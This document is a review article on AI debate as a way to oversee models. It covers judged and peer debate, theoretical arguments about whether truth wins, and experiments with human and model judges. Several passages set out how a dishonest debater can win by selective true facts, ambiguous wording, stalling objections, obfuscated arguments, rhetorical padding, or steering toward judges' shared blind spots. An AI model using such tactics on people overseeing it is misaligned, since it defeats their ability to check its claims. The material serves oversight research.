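# Whether AI debate favours true claims over persuasive, fluent and repeated ones

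## How a debate selects claims

In AI debate, AI models, usually large language models, argue about the answer to a question. The term covers two procedures. In judged debate, which began as a way to oversee AI systems whose work people cannot easily check, two debaters argue for opposing answers and a human or model judge picks one. In peer debate, which began as a way to get more accurate answers from models, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds, and a vote usually settles the result. Both procedures reduce many statements to one answer, keeping some and dropping others. A statement may be more likely to be kept if it is true, but also if it is well written, stated confidently, made last, repeated often or widely held.

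The question of whether the Earth is nearer to the Sun in January or July can illustrate both procedures. The right answer is January. The distance is about 147 million kilometres in early January and about 152 million in early July. People in the northern hemisphere may wrongly answer July because it is summer there.

### Judged debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) described debate as a game between two AI agents. Each agent answers the same question, then they take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." One agent's win is the other's loss, so training pushes both towards whatever convinces the judge. The proposal rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

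Suppose two debaters disagree about whether the Earth is closest to the Sun in January or July. The July debater first points to the heat of the northern summer. The January debater replies that the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons, and that distance from the Sun cannot explain why Australia has its winter in July. The July debater must now explain Australia's winter or change the subject. The judge, who cannot look up the answer, then picks a month.

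In the original game, neither agent has to lie, and both may answer January. Experiments usually assign the sides instead, because the test requires someone to defend the wrong answer. Irving and colleagues also did this, reasoning that if the honest side beats any liar, honesty is the best strategy and training should lead to it.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran the game with human debaters on questions about short stories that the judge could not read. The debaters wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's and then took turns. Each turn allowed 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations from the story. After every round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and then either stopped or accepted a small penalty for another round.

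Researchers compared debate with consultancy to find out what the opponent contributes. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. The judge can question the adviser but hears no opponent, so a judge of the January question might hear only the case for July. The adviser gets twice the space per turn, which keeps the amount of text per round the same as in debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, prefer a version in which the adviser defends its own answer, because consultancy can look artificially weak when the adviser must argue for something it would not endorse.

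### Peer debate

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the peer version of debate, which has no judge and no fixed sides. Several copies of a model first answer the question independently. Each copy then receives the others' answers and reasoning, with an instruction to update its own answer. This step repeats for a set number of rounds.

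With five agents, three might first answer January and two July. In the next round, one July agent might switch to January after reading about the tilt of the Earth's axis, while a January agent might switch to July after reading two accounts of hot Julys. After the last round, somebody counts the agents' answers.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, write the procedure as a formula. If x is the question and y(i,t) is the answer of agent i after round t, then

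y(i,t) = D(x; the answers that agent i can see from round t−1),

where D stands for one round of reading and revising. The final answer is V(y(1,T), …, y(N,T)), where N is the number of agents, T is the last round and V is the voting rule. V is normally a plain majority, though *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) also describes systems that wait for consensus or weight each vote by the agent's stated confidence.

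### Where claims are kept or lost

Most possible claims never enter a judged debate, because the debaters choose what to mention. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, debaters had shown the judge about 3.5% of the story by the end of the average debate. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater on the right side had failed to use important evidence, so the opponent never had to rebut it.

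When a debater makes a claim, the opponent can attack it or let it stand, and the judge can treat a claim left standing as agreed. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel to the judge. If one debater says that a certain pixel is green and the other declines to reveal it, the judge can accept that it is green. Under their rules, a debater also loses if a single flaw is exposed, however good their other points were, so the opponent does best to attack the weakest claim and ignore the rest.

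The judge then decides how much weight to give each claim. Some judges check claims, while others take them on trust. Elasky and colleagues saw the latter in the two pairs of models (out of five) for which debate brought no benefit. These judges summarised the critic's objection as if it were testimony, and they checked the proposed answer less often once a critic had spoken. Either way, the verdict settles only the answer, so a judge who picks January has not ruled on whether a claim about the tilt of the axis is true.

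In peer debate, unlike judged debate, no agent is assigned to attack claims. Each agent writes a new answer every round, using the question and the previous round's answers, so a claim survives only if an agent repeats it. Agents can drop a claim without giving a reason, whereas in a judged debate the judge still has the transcript and can consider an old claim at the end. When Du and colleagues had agents write biographies of computer scientists, the agents tended to leave out facts on which they disagreed. This removes invented facts, but presumably also true facts that only one agent produced.

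### Claims and answers

A true claim can support a false answer. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether Australia is warmer in January or July. The one arguing for July could point out that the planet as a whole is warmer in July than in January, because the northern hemisphere has more land and land heats faster than sea. This is true, but Australia is warmer in January. A false claim can also support the right answer. The debater arguing for January could say that Australia has its summer then because the Earth is closest to the Sun. A judge who believes this false explanation will still give the right answer.

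An agent can adopt a true claim during a debate and still give a wrong answer, as an exchange reported by Du and colleagues shows. The task was to count the gems in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The correct total is 595. One agent began with 40 rubies and a total of 225. After reading a peer's solution, it adopted the true claim that there were 140 rubies, but it wrongly subtracted 35 from the emeralds and answered 560. It reached 595 in the next round. Scoring only the answers would have shown no progress in the middle round, even though the agent had replaced a false claim with a true one.

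Irving and colleagues ran a small experiment in which two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed. Each program revealed real pixels to a judge that could see nothing else. When the judge saw six pixels and the liar had to commit to one wrong digit in advance, the honest program won on 88.9% of images. The liar won on the rest even though every claim it made about a pixel was true, typically by making a 4 look like a 9 or a 5 look like an 8.

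Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, show how badly a debate can mislead a judge even when the debaters reveal only true facts. In their model, each turn reveals one fact, and the judge updates on it by the rules of probability. Suppose the question is whether ten independent conditions all hold, and they do. The debater on the true side needs ten turns to show this, while the opponent can spend every turn on facts about something else. If each side gets five turns, and the judge gives every unseen condition an even chance, the judge ends up assigning the true answer a probability of 1 in 32. They prove that when a question depends on just one more fact than each side has turns, the worst-case error is the largest possible. Their judge ignores the fact that debaters choose what to reveal. A judge who took this into account might become suspicious of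 a debater who kept revealing irrelevant facts.

### The truth advantage and its rivals

The truth advantage is the amount by which a true claim is more likely to be kept than a false one that is alike in other respects. As a formula it is

P(kept | true, z) − P(kept | false, z),

where z holds the other respects fixed. Five of these matter most, and each is a rival explanation when a true claim lasts:

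- Fluency is how smooth and easy to read a text is, whatever it says.
- Expressed confidence is the certainty a speaker states or conveys, which may not match how often the speaker is right. Du and colleagues found that agents professed high confidence in their answers even when those answers contradicted one another.
- Speaking order matters because nobody can reply to the last claim. In the model of Kovařík and Carey, arguing second is never a disadvantage.
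- Repetition puts the same claim before the reader several times without adding evidence.
- Support is the number of agents who hold a claim at a given moment.

Truth's rivals, such as support, are hard to separate from it because they are often correlated with it. Suppose five agents each have an independent 60% chance of giving the correct answer, January, and in the next round everyone copies the majority without reading any of the reasoning. The majority says January about 68% of the time, so average accuracy rises from 60% to 68%. True answers outlast false ones here only because they tend to have more support, so the truth advantage at equal support is zero.

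Something close to this seems to happen in practice. Choi and colleagues compared debate with a vote taken before any debate began. Averaged over seven benchmarks, a small model scored 72.1% alone, 76.9% with a five-agent vote and 73.8% with the best of nine debate set-ups. According to *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents who start in a correct majority finish with the right answer more than 97% of the time. That is reassuring about stability, but it is little evidence of what agents would do in a wrong majority.

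Agreement among models is also weak evidence that a claim is true. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models judge whether programs were correct. One round of reading each other's verdicts raised unanimity from 39.5% to 95.2% but changed accuracy by less than one point. When Shu replaced the peers' verdicts with random ones and stock justifications, the rise in unanimity was still 69% as large.

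The best evidence that debate favours true claims over those with more initial support comes from cases in which Du and colleagues saw every agent start with a wrong answer and the group finish with the right one. Initial support cannot explain these cases, but reconsideration might. In Shu's experiment, asking the models to reconsider without seeing their peers' answers reproduced 79.6% of the rise in unanimity. A model that corrects its own arithmetic on a second attempt has not chosen a true claim over someone else's false one.

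Judged debate has the same problem in another form, because the judge may have known the answer all along. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, therefore asked judges for their answer before the debate as well as after it. Human judges went from 41.3% correct to 57.6%, while consultancy produced no gain. Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, with no beliefs planted in its instructions, was right 79% of the time after the debate. On its own that looks like a success for debate. Before the debate it had been right 85% of the time. (The drop falls just short of statistical significance.)

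The same experiments contain a comparison close to the definition of the truth advantage. After the debates, panels of model judges discussed the question among themselves. Carro and colleagues looked only at judges in the minority, which holds support roughly fixed. In three-member panels built from a single model, minority judges abandoned a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time, so being right was, if anything, a disadvantage. In panels that mixed different models the order reversed, to 18.7% for right answers and 25.8% for wrong ones. The effect of mixing is within the noise for panels of three but clear for panels of seven, so the truth advantage may depend a good deal on which models are on the panel.

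### Questions with known answers

All of these measurements need ground truth for scoring, meaning a correct answer that the experimenters know and the judge or voting agents do not. Michael and colleagues took it from reading-comprehension questions about science fiction stories, because a judge cannot already know the plot of an obscure story. In 91% of the debates, judges' opening probabilities were between 45% and 55%. Shu got it by running each program against a full set of tests.

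Such tests differ from debate's intended use, which *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes as tasks with subjective or fuzzy descriptions, where even an expert would struggle to judge the output directly. Nobody can count the judge's mistakes on those tasks, because a dispute about immigration policy can't be checked against an almanac as the January debate can. As a substitute, Irving and colleagues suggested giving the debaters information that the judge cannot see, so that knowing more stands in for thinking better. It is uncertain whether the results carry over. Elasky and colleagues, who used code and logic puzzles so that they could check every verdict, call the extension to fuzzier subjects a hypothesis.

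The official answers used to score a debate can themselves be doubtful. Michael and colleagues attributed 13% of the debates their judges got wrong partly to bad questions. Using the debaters' ratings, they estimated that a perfect judge would agree with the official answers only about 92.5% of the time.

The truth advantage is also hard to measure because ground truth normally covers answers, not the claims behind them. Du and colleagues came closer to checking claims by compiling reference facts about 524 computer scientists and having a model check each fact against the biographies the agents wrote. But the check does not cover claims missing from the reference list, so an invented prize that the list does not mention would not change the score. Measuring whether true claims outlast false ones requires a label for every claim the agents make, including the ones they later drop.

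## The argument that truth has an advantage

The hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie rests on an argument about judged debate. It has three premises:

1. A false answer rests on at least one flawed step.
2. An equally able opponent can find that step and gains by exposing it.
3. The judge can check that one step, even if the whole argument is too long or too difficult to check.

If all three hold, a debater who defends a false answer loses to an honest opponent, so honesty is the winning strategy.

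In the debate between January and July, the false step is the claim that the northern summer is hot because the Sun is closer. The judge can check it by considering that Australia has winter at the same time. The July debater can't expose a false step in a sound case for January, because there isn't one. Truth therefore need not be more persuasive than falsehood, since a judge who at first found the case for July more appealing could still reject it once the opponent had shown where it fails.

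The argument matters most for reasoning that is too long for anyone to check in full. Suppose a claim rests on ten smaller claims, each of those rests on ten more, and so on, down to 100,000 claims at the fifth level. At each level, the opponent picks the sub-claim it believes to be false, and the other debater has to defend it. The judge then checks only one claim at the bottom. Irving and colleagues used an idealised version of this procedure to argue that debate could settle questions far harder than any the judge could answer alone. Their proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and much of the later theory deals with debaters whose computing power is limited.

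### False answers without a false step

A debater can mislead a judge using only true statements, as the liar did in the digit experiment. A bad argument can also have no clearly wrong step. If a conclusion depends on ten independent steps, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 35%, yet an opponent who attacks any one step would be disputing a claim that is probably true.

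The usual reply is that the flaw then lies in the inference from the facts to the answer, which the opponent can attack. This requires debaters to make claims about what the facts mean. Kovařík and Carey imagine a debater who says that a brown patch in a photograph is a dog's ear, while the opponent says it is a collar on a white cat. Defending either explanation requires further claims about the picture, and eventually one of these is specific enough for the judge to check against a pixel. A liar will therefore probably have to say something false, which might never happen if debaters only had to point at real pixels.

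Dishonest debaters can also exploit ambiguous language. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that this could win debates in early trials that OpenAI ran with human debaters. If a word changes meaning between turns, every statement may be true in some sense. One possible remedy is to save a copy of each debater at the start and let the opponent question the copy, which has no record of the debate and so cannot adjust a definition to suit the debate. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* uses a saved copy, resetting it after every question, to keep a debater's answers consistent.

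### Finding the flaw and exposing it

Debaters have a reason to expose each other's errors because one side's gain is the other's loss. Kovařík and Carey warn that this incentive can vanish if the rules reward both sides at once, for example when both answers look good. Each debater might then gain by keeping quiet about the other's mistakes. Even under strict win-or-lose scoring, debaters in training may never find the winning objection. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore includes "exploration guarantees", some assurance that the debaters have tried a wide enough range of strategies, among the conditions for debate to work.

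Experimenters usually use the same model for both debaters so that they are equally skilled. Otherwise, a stronger debater might win from a weaker position, as happens in Go. But equally skilled debaters may still face tasks of unequal difficulty, since hiding an error can be easier than finding one. Skill also helps both sides. Michael and colleagues thought judges would do better if honest debaters used the evidence more skilfully, but they expected dishonest debaters to improve as well.

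### Checking a single step

There is good evidence that judges fail at their part of the debate, even though it looks easier than the debaters' part. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) includes a close reading of 24 debates that its strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, got wrong. Twelve concerned short logic puzzles. In 11 of these, the judge made a logical error of its own. The losing debater had often correctly named the flaw in the other side's argument, as the theory requires, but the judge did not make use of it. The other 12 debates concerned common misconceptions. In six of these, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited the wrong answer.

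Human judges have their own weaknesses. Michael and colleagues found that in 29% of the debates that judges got wrong, the dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition the judge held. In 25%, the judge stopped the debate too early. Only 4% were debates that even an attentive judge would have found hard to follow.

Style can also change a verdict. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had models write 68 debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In 64 of them, they rewrote one side's turns to be wordier, fuller of jargon, logically fallacious or built around an early piece of information that influences how readers judge what follows. Then 369 people each judged one debate. The rewriting moved verdicts towards the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points (95%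 confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), averaged over debates where that side was right and debates where it was wrong.

This probably overstates the typical effect, because Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six model judges. They also left the other side's turns unchanged, so nobody in the debate objected to the padding or the fallacies. The experiment shows that judges often miss such tricks on their own. The argument depends on whether they would still miss them after an opponent pointed them out, which is still an open question.

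One reply is that the debate can continue until the disputed step is simple enough for the judge to assess. Designers can also set rules about what a debater may rely on. Under one set of judge instructions in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a mathematical solution counts as incorrect if it relies on an advanced result without proving it. A debater then cannot win by citing a theorem that the judge cannot check and that may not exist. Both remedies make debates longer, which has its own drawbacks.

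### Feature debates

The model in which Kovařík and Carey showed that true facts can mislead a judge also shows how length matters. They call it feature debate, because each turn reveals one fact, or feature, of the world. The question asks for a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of the facts. Both debaters know every fact. Each gives an answer, and they then reveal one fact each per round for N rounds. The judge starts with the right probabilities for how the facts are distributed and ends with a belief b. If the answers are a₁ and a₂, the first debater's reward is

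|b − a₂| − |b − a₁|,

and the second debater's reward is the same number with the opposite sign. A debater wins by having answered closer to what the judge ends up believing. Nobody lies about a fact, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could check it. The model therefore grants that judges can check a single step, and it tests whether that is enough.

If the answer depends on at most N facts, an honest debater can use its N turns to reveal all of them, whatever the opponent does. The judge will then believe the right answer, so no other answer can beat it.

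With N+1 relevant facts, the guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the earlier question had three conditions instead of ten, all three hold, so that the right answer is 1, and each side has two turns. The honest debater can reveal only two conditions and the opponent reveals none, so the judge's answer is the probability that the third condition had at the start. If that was 50%, the judge is off by 0.5. If it was 1%, the judge is off by 0.99, and the error approaches its maximum of 1 as the third condition becomes less likely. In the 1% case, a debater who truthfully answered 1 against an opponent who answered 0.01 would receive −0.99. Both debaters do best to answer 0.01, so honesty is a losing strategy here.

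The two debaters' four turns would be enough to reveal three facts, but one debater gains from the judge's ignorance. The same can happen when the question favours neither side. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of the three conditions hold, and each has a 50% chance of holding. Until the judge has seen all three, the last one could still make the answer yes or no, so the judge's belief stays at 0.5. Either debater can keep it there by staying silent about the conditions, and the judge is then off by 0.5 whatever the facts are.

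An opponent can also stall. Kovařík and Carey describe objections that seem to defeat the honest debater's case until the debater reveals the facts that resolve them. If each objection takes one turn to raise and two to answer, an opponent with five turns can raise objections that take ten turns to answer, when the honest debater has only five.

Truth can lose even when all the facts are independent and each side presents its strongest ones first. Suppose ten facts each double the odds of the true answer, while two facts each multiply the odds of the false answer by eight. Starting from even odds, the evidence as a whole favours the true answer by 16 to 1. But if each side presents one fact per round, after two rounds the judge has seen evidence worth a factor of 4 for the true answer and 64 for the false one, and favours the false answer by 16 to 1. The judge favours the true answer only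 from the seventh round. A true claim with a lot of weak support therefore needs a longer debate than one with a single decisive proof.

Debate does better when a few facts matter much more than the rest. Kovařík and Carey analysed a version in which each turn reveals one binary digit of a fact, and each fact can change the answer by at most half as much as the fact before it. If L measures how far the answer can vary overall, the error after N rounds is at most L divided by 2 to the power of √N, with √N rounded down. For L = 1, that is 1/4 after four rounds and 1/16 after sixteen, long before the judge has seen everything. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) reaches a related result in a different family of models, where a judge can achieve a very low error if the debater who should win usually has many more moves available than the opponent. The situation is nearly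 reversed when the question is whether many conditions all hold, because almost any irrelevant fact will help the wrong side.

### Obfuscated arguments

Real debaters do not know every fact, and a debater may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described this in 2020 and called it the problem of obfuscated arguments.

Suppose a debater, Alice, claims that a thousand-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into a million ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. Her opponent, Bob, knows that the number is not prime, because fast tests can show this without finding the factors. But finding the factors may take far more computing than either debater has, so neither knows which claim is false.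 If Bob has to name one, he has a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

Bob could win this debate by showing the judge the fast test, but many questions offer no such shortcut. The judge then sees a long argument in which Bob cannot point to an error, whether Alice is right or wrong. Accepting such arguments rewards liars, but rejecting them punishes honest debaters whose subject is complicated. Making the debaters equally able does not help, because building the argument takes much less work than finding its flaw.

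An early response, doubly-efficient debate, lets the honest side win with a modest amount of computation. But according to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, it solves only a limited class of problems.

### Prover-estimator debate and its successor

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025), Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each one is true, and together these imply a probability for the main claim. Alice must then pick a sub-claim and argue that Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. If she has hidden the flaw so well that she can't find it herself, she will struggle to show that any particular estimate is badly wrong.

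Suppose both sides agree that a claim is true if most of the 99 papers on a subject are sound and support it. Alice says that 66 do, but only 49 of those do. Bob can't tell which 17 are bad, so he gives each of the 66 a probability of about 74%, and the expected total of 49 is one short of a majority. Alice could object that 74% is too low for a paper she knows to be sound. But if she can tell good papers from bad ones, an opponent of similar ability can learn to do the same and adjust his estimates.

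The method works only under the stability assumption, which is that small errors in the estimates make little difference to the conclusion. The argument about the prime number violates it. If Bob gives each of the million ranges a 99.9999% chance of containing no factor, and treats them as independent, his estimates imply about a 37% chance that the number is prime, but raising every estimate to 100% makes it certain. A judge would have to tell 99.9999% from 100% to know who was right.

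The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) handles the same class of problems with simpler rules. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob can then object that her conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in the sub-claims, and if he can show this, she loses. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, with prescribed probabilities, and the debate continues there. After a fixed number of levels, the judge checks whatever claim is left.

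If Alice says that two thirds of the papers support her when the majority are actually against her, she must have lied about at least a sixth of all the papers. Checking a random paper from those she says support her therefore exposes a lie with a probability of at least (1/6)/(2/3), or 1/4. If she says that 50 of the 99 papers support her, a single false claim of support is enough to overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The rules let him avoid this by objecting that the claim is too sensitive.

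The measure of sensitivity, fractional block sensitivity (ρ), is 4 in the two-thirds case and 50 in the 50-of-99 case. Bob's chance of picking a false sub-claim is at least 1/ρ at each level, so his chance of doing so at all d levels is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, he has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie on each attempt, and about 190 attempts give him a 95% chance of catching one. Checking every claim at the bottom would take 99³ checks, or almost a million.

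The new guarantees are stronger than those of prover-estimator debate. In the older protocol, Bob has a winning answer to any dishonest strategy, but that answer depends on the strategy, possibly in complicated ways, and the guarantee holds only on average over many questions. In the new protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other debater does. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also proves that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only by asking for verdicts, because the number of verdicts it needs grows in proportion to ρᵈ.

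This gives truth a provable advantage, but only for some kinds of argument. A proof that needs all 100 of its steps to be right has a ρ of 100, and the feature debate about three conditions is a small case of the same thing. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* defends the restriction by arguing that people should distrust an argument that combines many fuzzy judgements and fails if any one of them is wrong. That seems right for social science but less convincing for mathematics and software, where one bad line can ruin the whole, although computers can often check the lines. The protocol also requires both sides to agree beforehand on how the sub-claims combine, and it assumes the judge's verdict on the last claim is correct.

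### Errors that judges share

Random errors by judges do limited harm, because asking again or asking several people averages them out. Systematic errors recur every time judges meet a certain question, so asking again does not help, and debaters can learn to look for such questions. Suppose a judge is wrong about only 1% of claims, and a dishonest debater can steer the debate to any one of 300 claims. If the errors are independent, there is about a 95% chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of the 300. UK AISI makes the similar general point that a judge may be right about nearly all the questions people normally meet and still be wrong about most of those that trained debaters arrive at.

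*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) shows that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, according to Carro and colleagues. Voudouris and colleagues argue that juries of diverse judges could reduce the risk. In general, a trick has to work on most of a jury's members, which is harder if each has different blind spots.

The mathematics behind this is Condorcet's jury theorem. *Accord* (2026), a design for juries that settle disputes on a blockchain, gives the formula. If each of N judges (an odd number) is right with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

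P = Σ C(N,k) pᵏ (1−p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (N+1)/2 to N,

where C(N,k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from N. Nine judges who are each right 70% of the time give the right verdict about 90% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance of being right about the claim in dispute, the figure falls to 27%, which is worse than a single judge. A jury therefore protects against a dishonest debater only if there are few claims about which most of its members are wrong.

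Judges also tend to make the same mistakes. By a formula in *SLMJury* (2026), voting among seven judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance of the panel's errors less than voting between two independent judges. In the paper's tests of small language models, the best three-judge jury beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points. Carro and colleagues found that when most judges on a single-model panel shared a false belief, voting preserved the error and adding judges did not help, as Voudouris and colleagues had predicted.

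Another approach is to design the rules to allow for the judge's errors. In a protocol that UK AISI describes, Alice argues for a claim and Bob may overrule the judge's answers to a small fraction ε of all questions. Alice can then win only if her argument holds up despite that many errors. Wei Dai objected in a comment that a small fraction of all questions might include every question relevant to the dispute. With a million possible questions and an ε of 1%, Bob can overrule 10,000 answers. Those could cover everything the judge knows about the Earth's orbit, in which case Alice would lose a debate about the orbit even if she were right.

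Dai also asked how anyone could measure ε when nobody knows the right answers. Geoffrey Irving, who wrote the proposal, replied that teams of experts with more time can sometimes supply better answers for comparison. When they can't, designers could raise ε until the debates stop being useful and then lower it a little. The safety margin would then depend on how large an ε the task can tolerate, not on how often the judges are actually wrong.

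### What peer debate lacks

The argument that truth has an advantage does not apply to peer debate, which Elasky and colleagues treat as a distinct method. A false answer still rests on a flawed step, but no agent gains by exposing that step and no judge checks for it. An agent that reads a flawed argument may adopt it, and the other agents will then see it twice in the next round.

*Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which debaters' joint accuracy rises steadily as the debate goes on, provided they never accept an invalid argument. If they sometimes accept one, it can lead them to rule out the truth, and later arguments may take them further from it. In long debates where this can happen, strategies that involve less arguing do better.

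Agents in a peer debate may check each other's reasoning even without a reward for doing so. Any truth advantage then depends on how well the models recognise a sound argument, and on whether they act on it when the majority disagrees. Carro and colleagues found that minority judges in their single-model panels gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, and suggest that this could challenge the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But those panels worked much like a peer debate, so they are weak evidence about judged debate. Carro and colleagues also offer another explanation, that the judges with planted false beliefs may simply have held to their instructions more firmly.

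## How often judges pick the true side

If judges can check the steps in the debaters' arguments, they should pick the true side more often after a debate than before it. Researchers have tested this since 2022 by staging debates on questions with known answers and counting the correct verdicts. In most of these experiments, human judges did better after a debate. Model judges sometimes did better and sometimes worse, apparently depending on whether the debaters knew something the judge didn't.

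### What a fair test needs

The share of correct verdicts after a debate means little unless experimenters also know what judges believed beforehand. They can ask the judges before the debate or have a separate group answer without one. Asking the judges also shows who changed their minds. A score that stays at 60% could mean that no judge switched answers, or that as many switched to the wrong answer as to the right one.

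The comparison with consultancy also depends on how the adviser's side is chosen. If the adviser argues for the wrong answer half the time, a judge who believes every word scores 50%, and *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* acknowledges that this probably makes consultancy easy to beat. If the adviser chooses its own side, a trusting judge does as well as the adviser, which can make consultancy hard to beat. In that paper's tests, the adviser chose correctly on 84% of the text-only questions where it had no more information than the judge, so a judge could score 84% without ever telling a true claim from a false one. The informative cases are the other 16%, where the adviser argued for the wrong answer.

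Experimenters also need to swap the order of the arguments, or at least randomise it. If the true side always came first, a judge who always believed the first speaker would score 100%. Some small models do heavily favour either the first or the second argument.

### Hiding the text from the judge

Debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy in the first two trials with human debaters, which Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran in 2022. The judges answered reading-comprehension questions without full access to the text. Each side had one turn in the first trial and two in the second.

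Michael and colleagues had more success. Their judges saw only quotations from the text. Nineteen people took part, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Nearly all of them had started close to 50%, so they must have learned most of what they needed from the debaters.

The debates were also shorter than the consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0, and the judges saw slightly less of the story per round. So the better verdicts can't have come from judges seeing more evidence. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent has had the chance to refute it and hasn't. A lone consultant's claims lack that support, so the consultant has to quote more.

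The ten-point gap is somewhat uncertain because the team began collecting debates in February 2023 but didn't develop the consultancy comparison until June, and the mix of participants changed in between. The gap also depends on how well the consultants lie. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, there was no real difference, with judges right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 lied so badly that judges were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). It also debated poorly, and 35% of what it quoted in debates had already appeared, compared with 3% for people.

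*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* then varied whether the judge could see the text. The experiments covered nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as debater and four models of different strength as judges. In three of the sets, only the debaters could read a source text. On these, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better with debate than with consultancy or when answering unaided. All four judges did better when they read the text themselves than when they judged a debate about it. Khan and colleagues had found the same order a few months earlier on one set of stories.

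Much of the benefit disappeared when the debaters had no text hidden from the judge. On the text-only questions, debate still beat consultancy but did not consistently beat unaided answering. GPT-3.5 did slightly better with debate (p = 0.037), and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear change. Gemma 7B did worse with debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself.

Two other results from the same experiments favour debate. When one debater picked its own side and picked wrongly, judges noticed far more often than they did with a lone adviser, although they were also somewhat less likely to accept a right choice. In a separate tournament, all five debaters won more easily when they argued for the right answer. Comparing each debater with itself controls for general skill, but not for skill at lying. Developers had trained these models to be honest, which may have made them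 worse at defending false answers.

### Judges who already have a view

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people had strong views, unlike obscure science fiction stories. The study used 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. From a survey of 650 people in the United States, the researchers selected as judges 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. Judges gave an answer, followed three rounds of argument between two copies of GPT-4o, which they could question, and then answered again.

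Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy fell slightly under consultancy, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Mainstream judges and sceptics gained almost equally from debate, rising from 64.2% to 71.1% and from 62.0% to 69.0% respectively. Under consultancy, mainstream judges fell from 63.4% to 55.9%, while sceptics rose from 59.3% to 64.3%.

Rahman and colleagues report that judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, by 15.2 percentage points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics. About half of the 15.2-point difference arose because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate. The sceptics' 4.7-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.2), and a test of whether the two groups responded differently was also inconclusive (p = 0.13).

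The judges in the two conditions were not quite comparable either. All 68 people did consultancy first, and the researchers picked 51 of them to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These 51 seem to have known little more about COVID-19, since their initial answers were only slightly better. But they may have read arguments more carefully, and they already had practice from consultancy.

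To see whether the results held on another subject, Rahman and colleagues tested 184 claims about the climate using only AI judges, GPT-4o and the small model Qwen2.5-7B. A lone adviser raised the judges' accuracy when it was right and sharply lowered it when it was wrong, while debate gave steadier results. This is weaker evidence than the COVID-19 experiment, in part because 146 of the claims were true, so a model that called every claim true would have scored nearly 80%.

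### A hundred pairs of statements

Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments on which most people have only weak opinions, such as mirror molecules and exascale computers. They wrote ten pairs of statements about each, one true and one false. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that the country funded research into such flights and then gave up because they were not viable. The team based the true statements on reliable sources but had no outside experts check the pairs.

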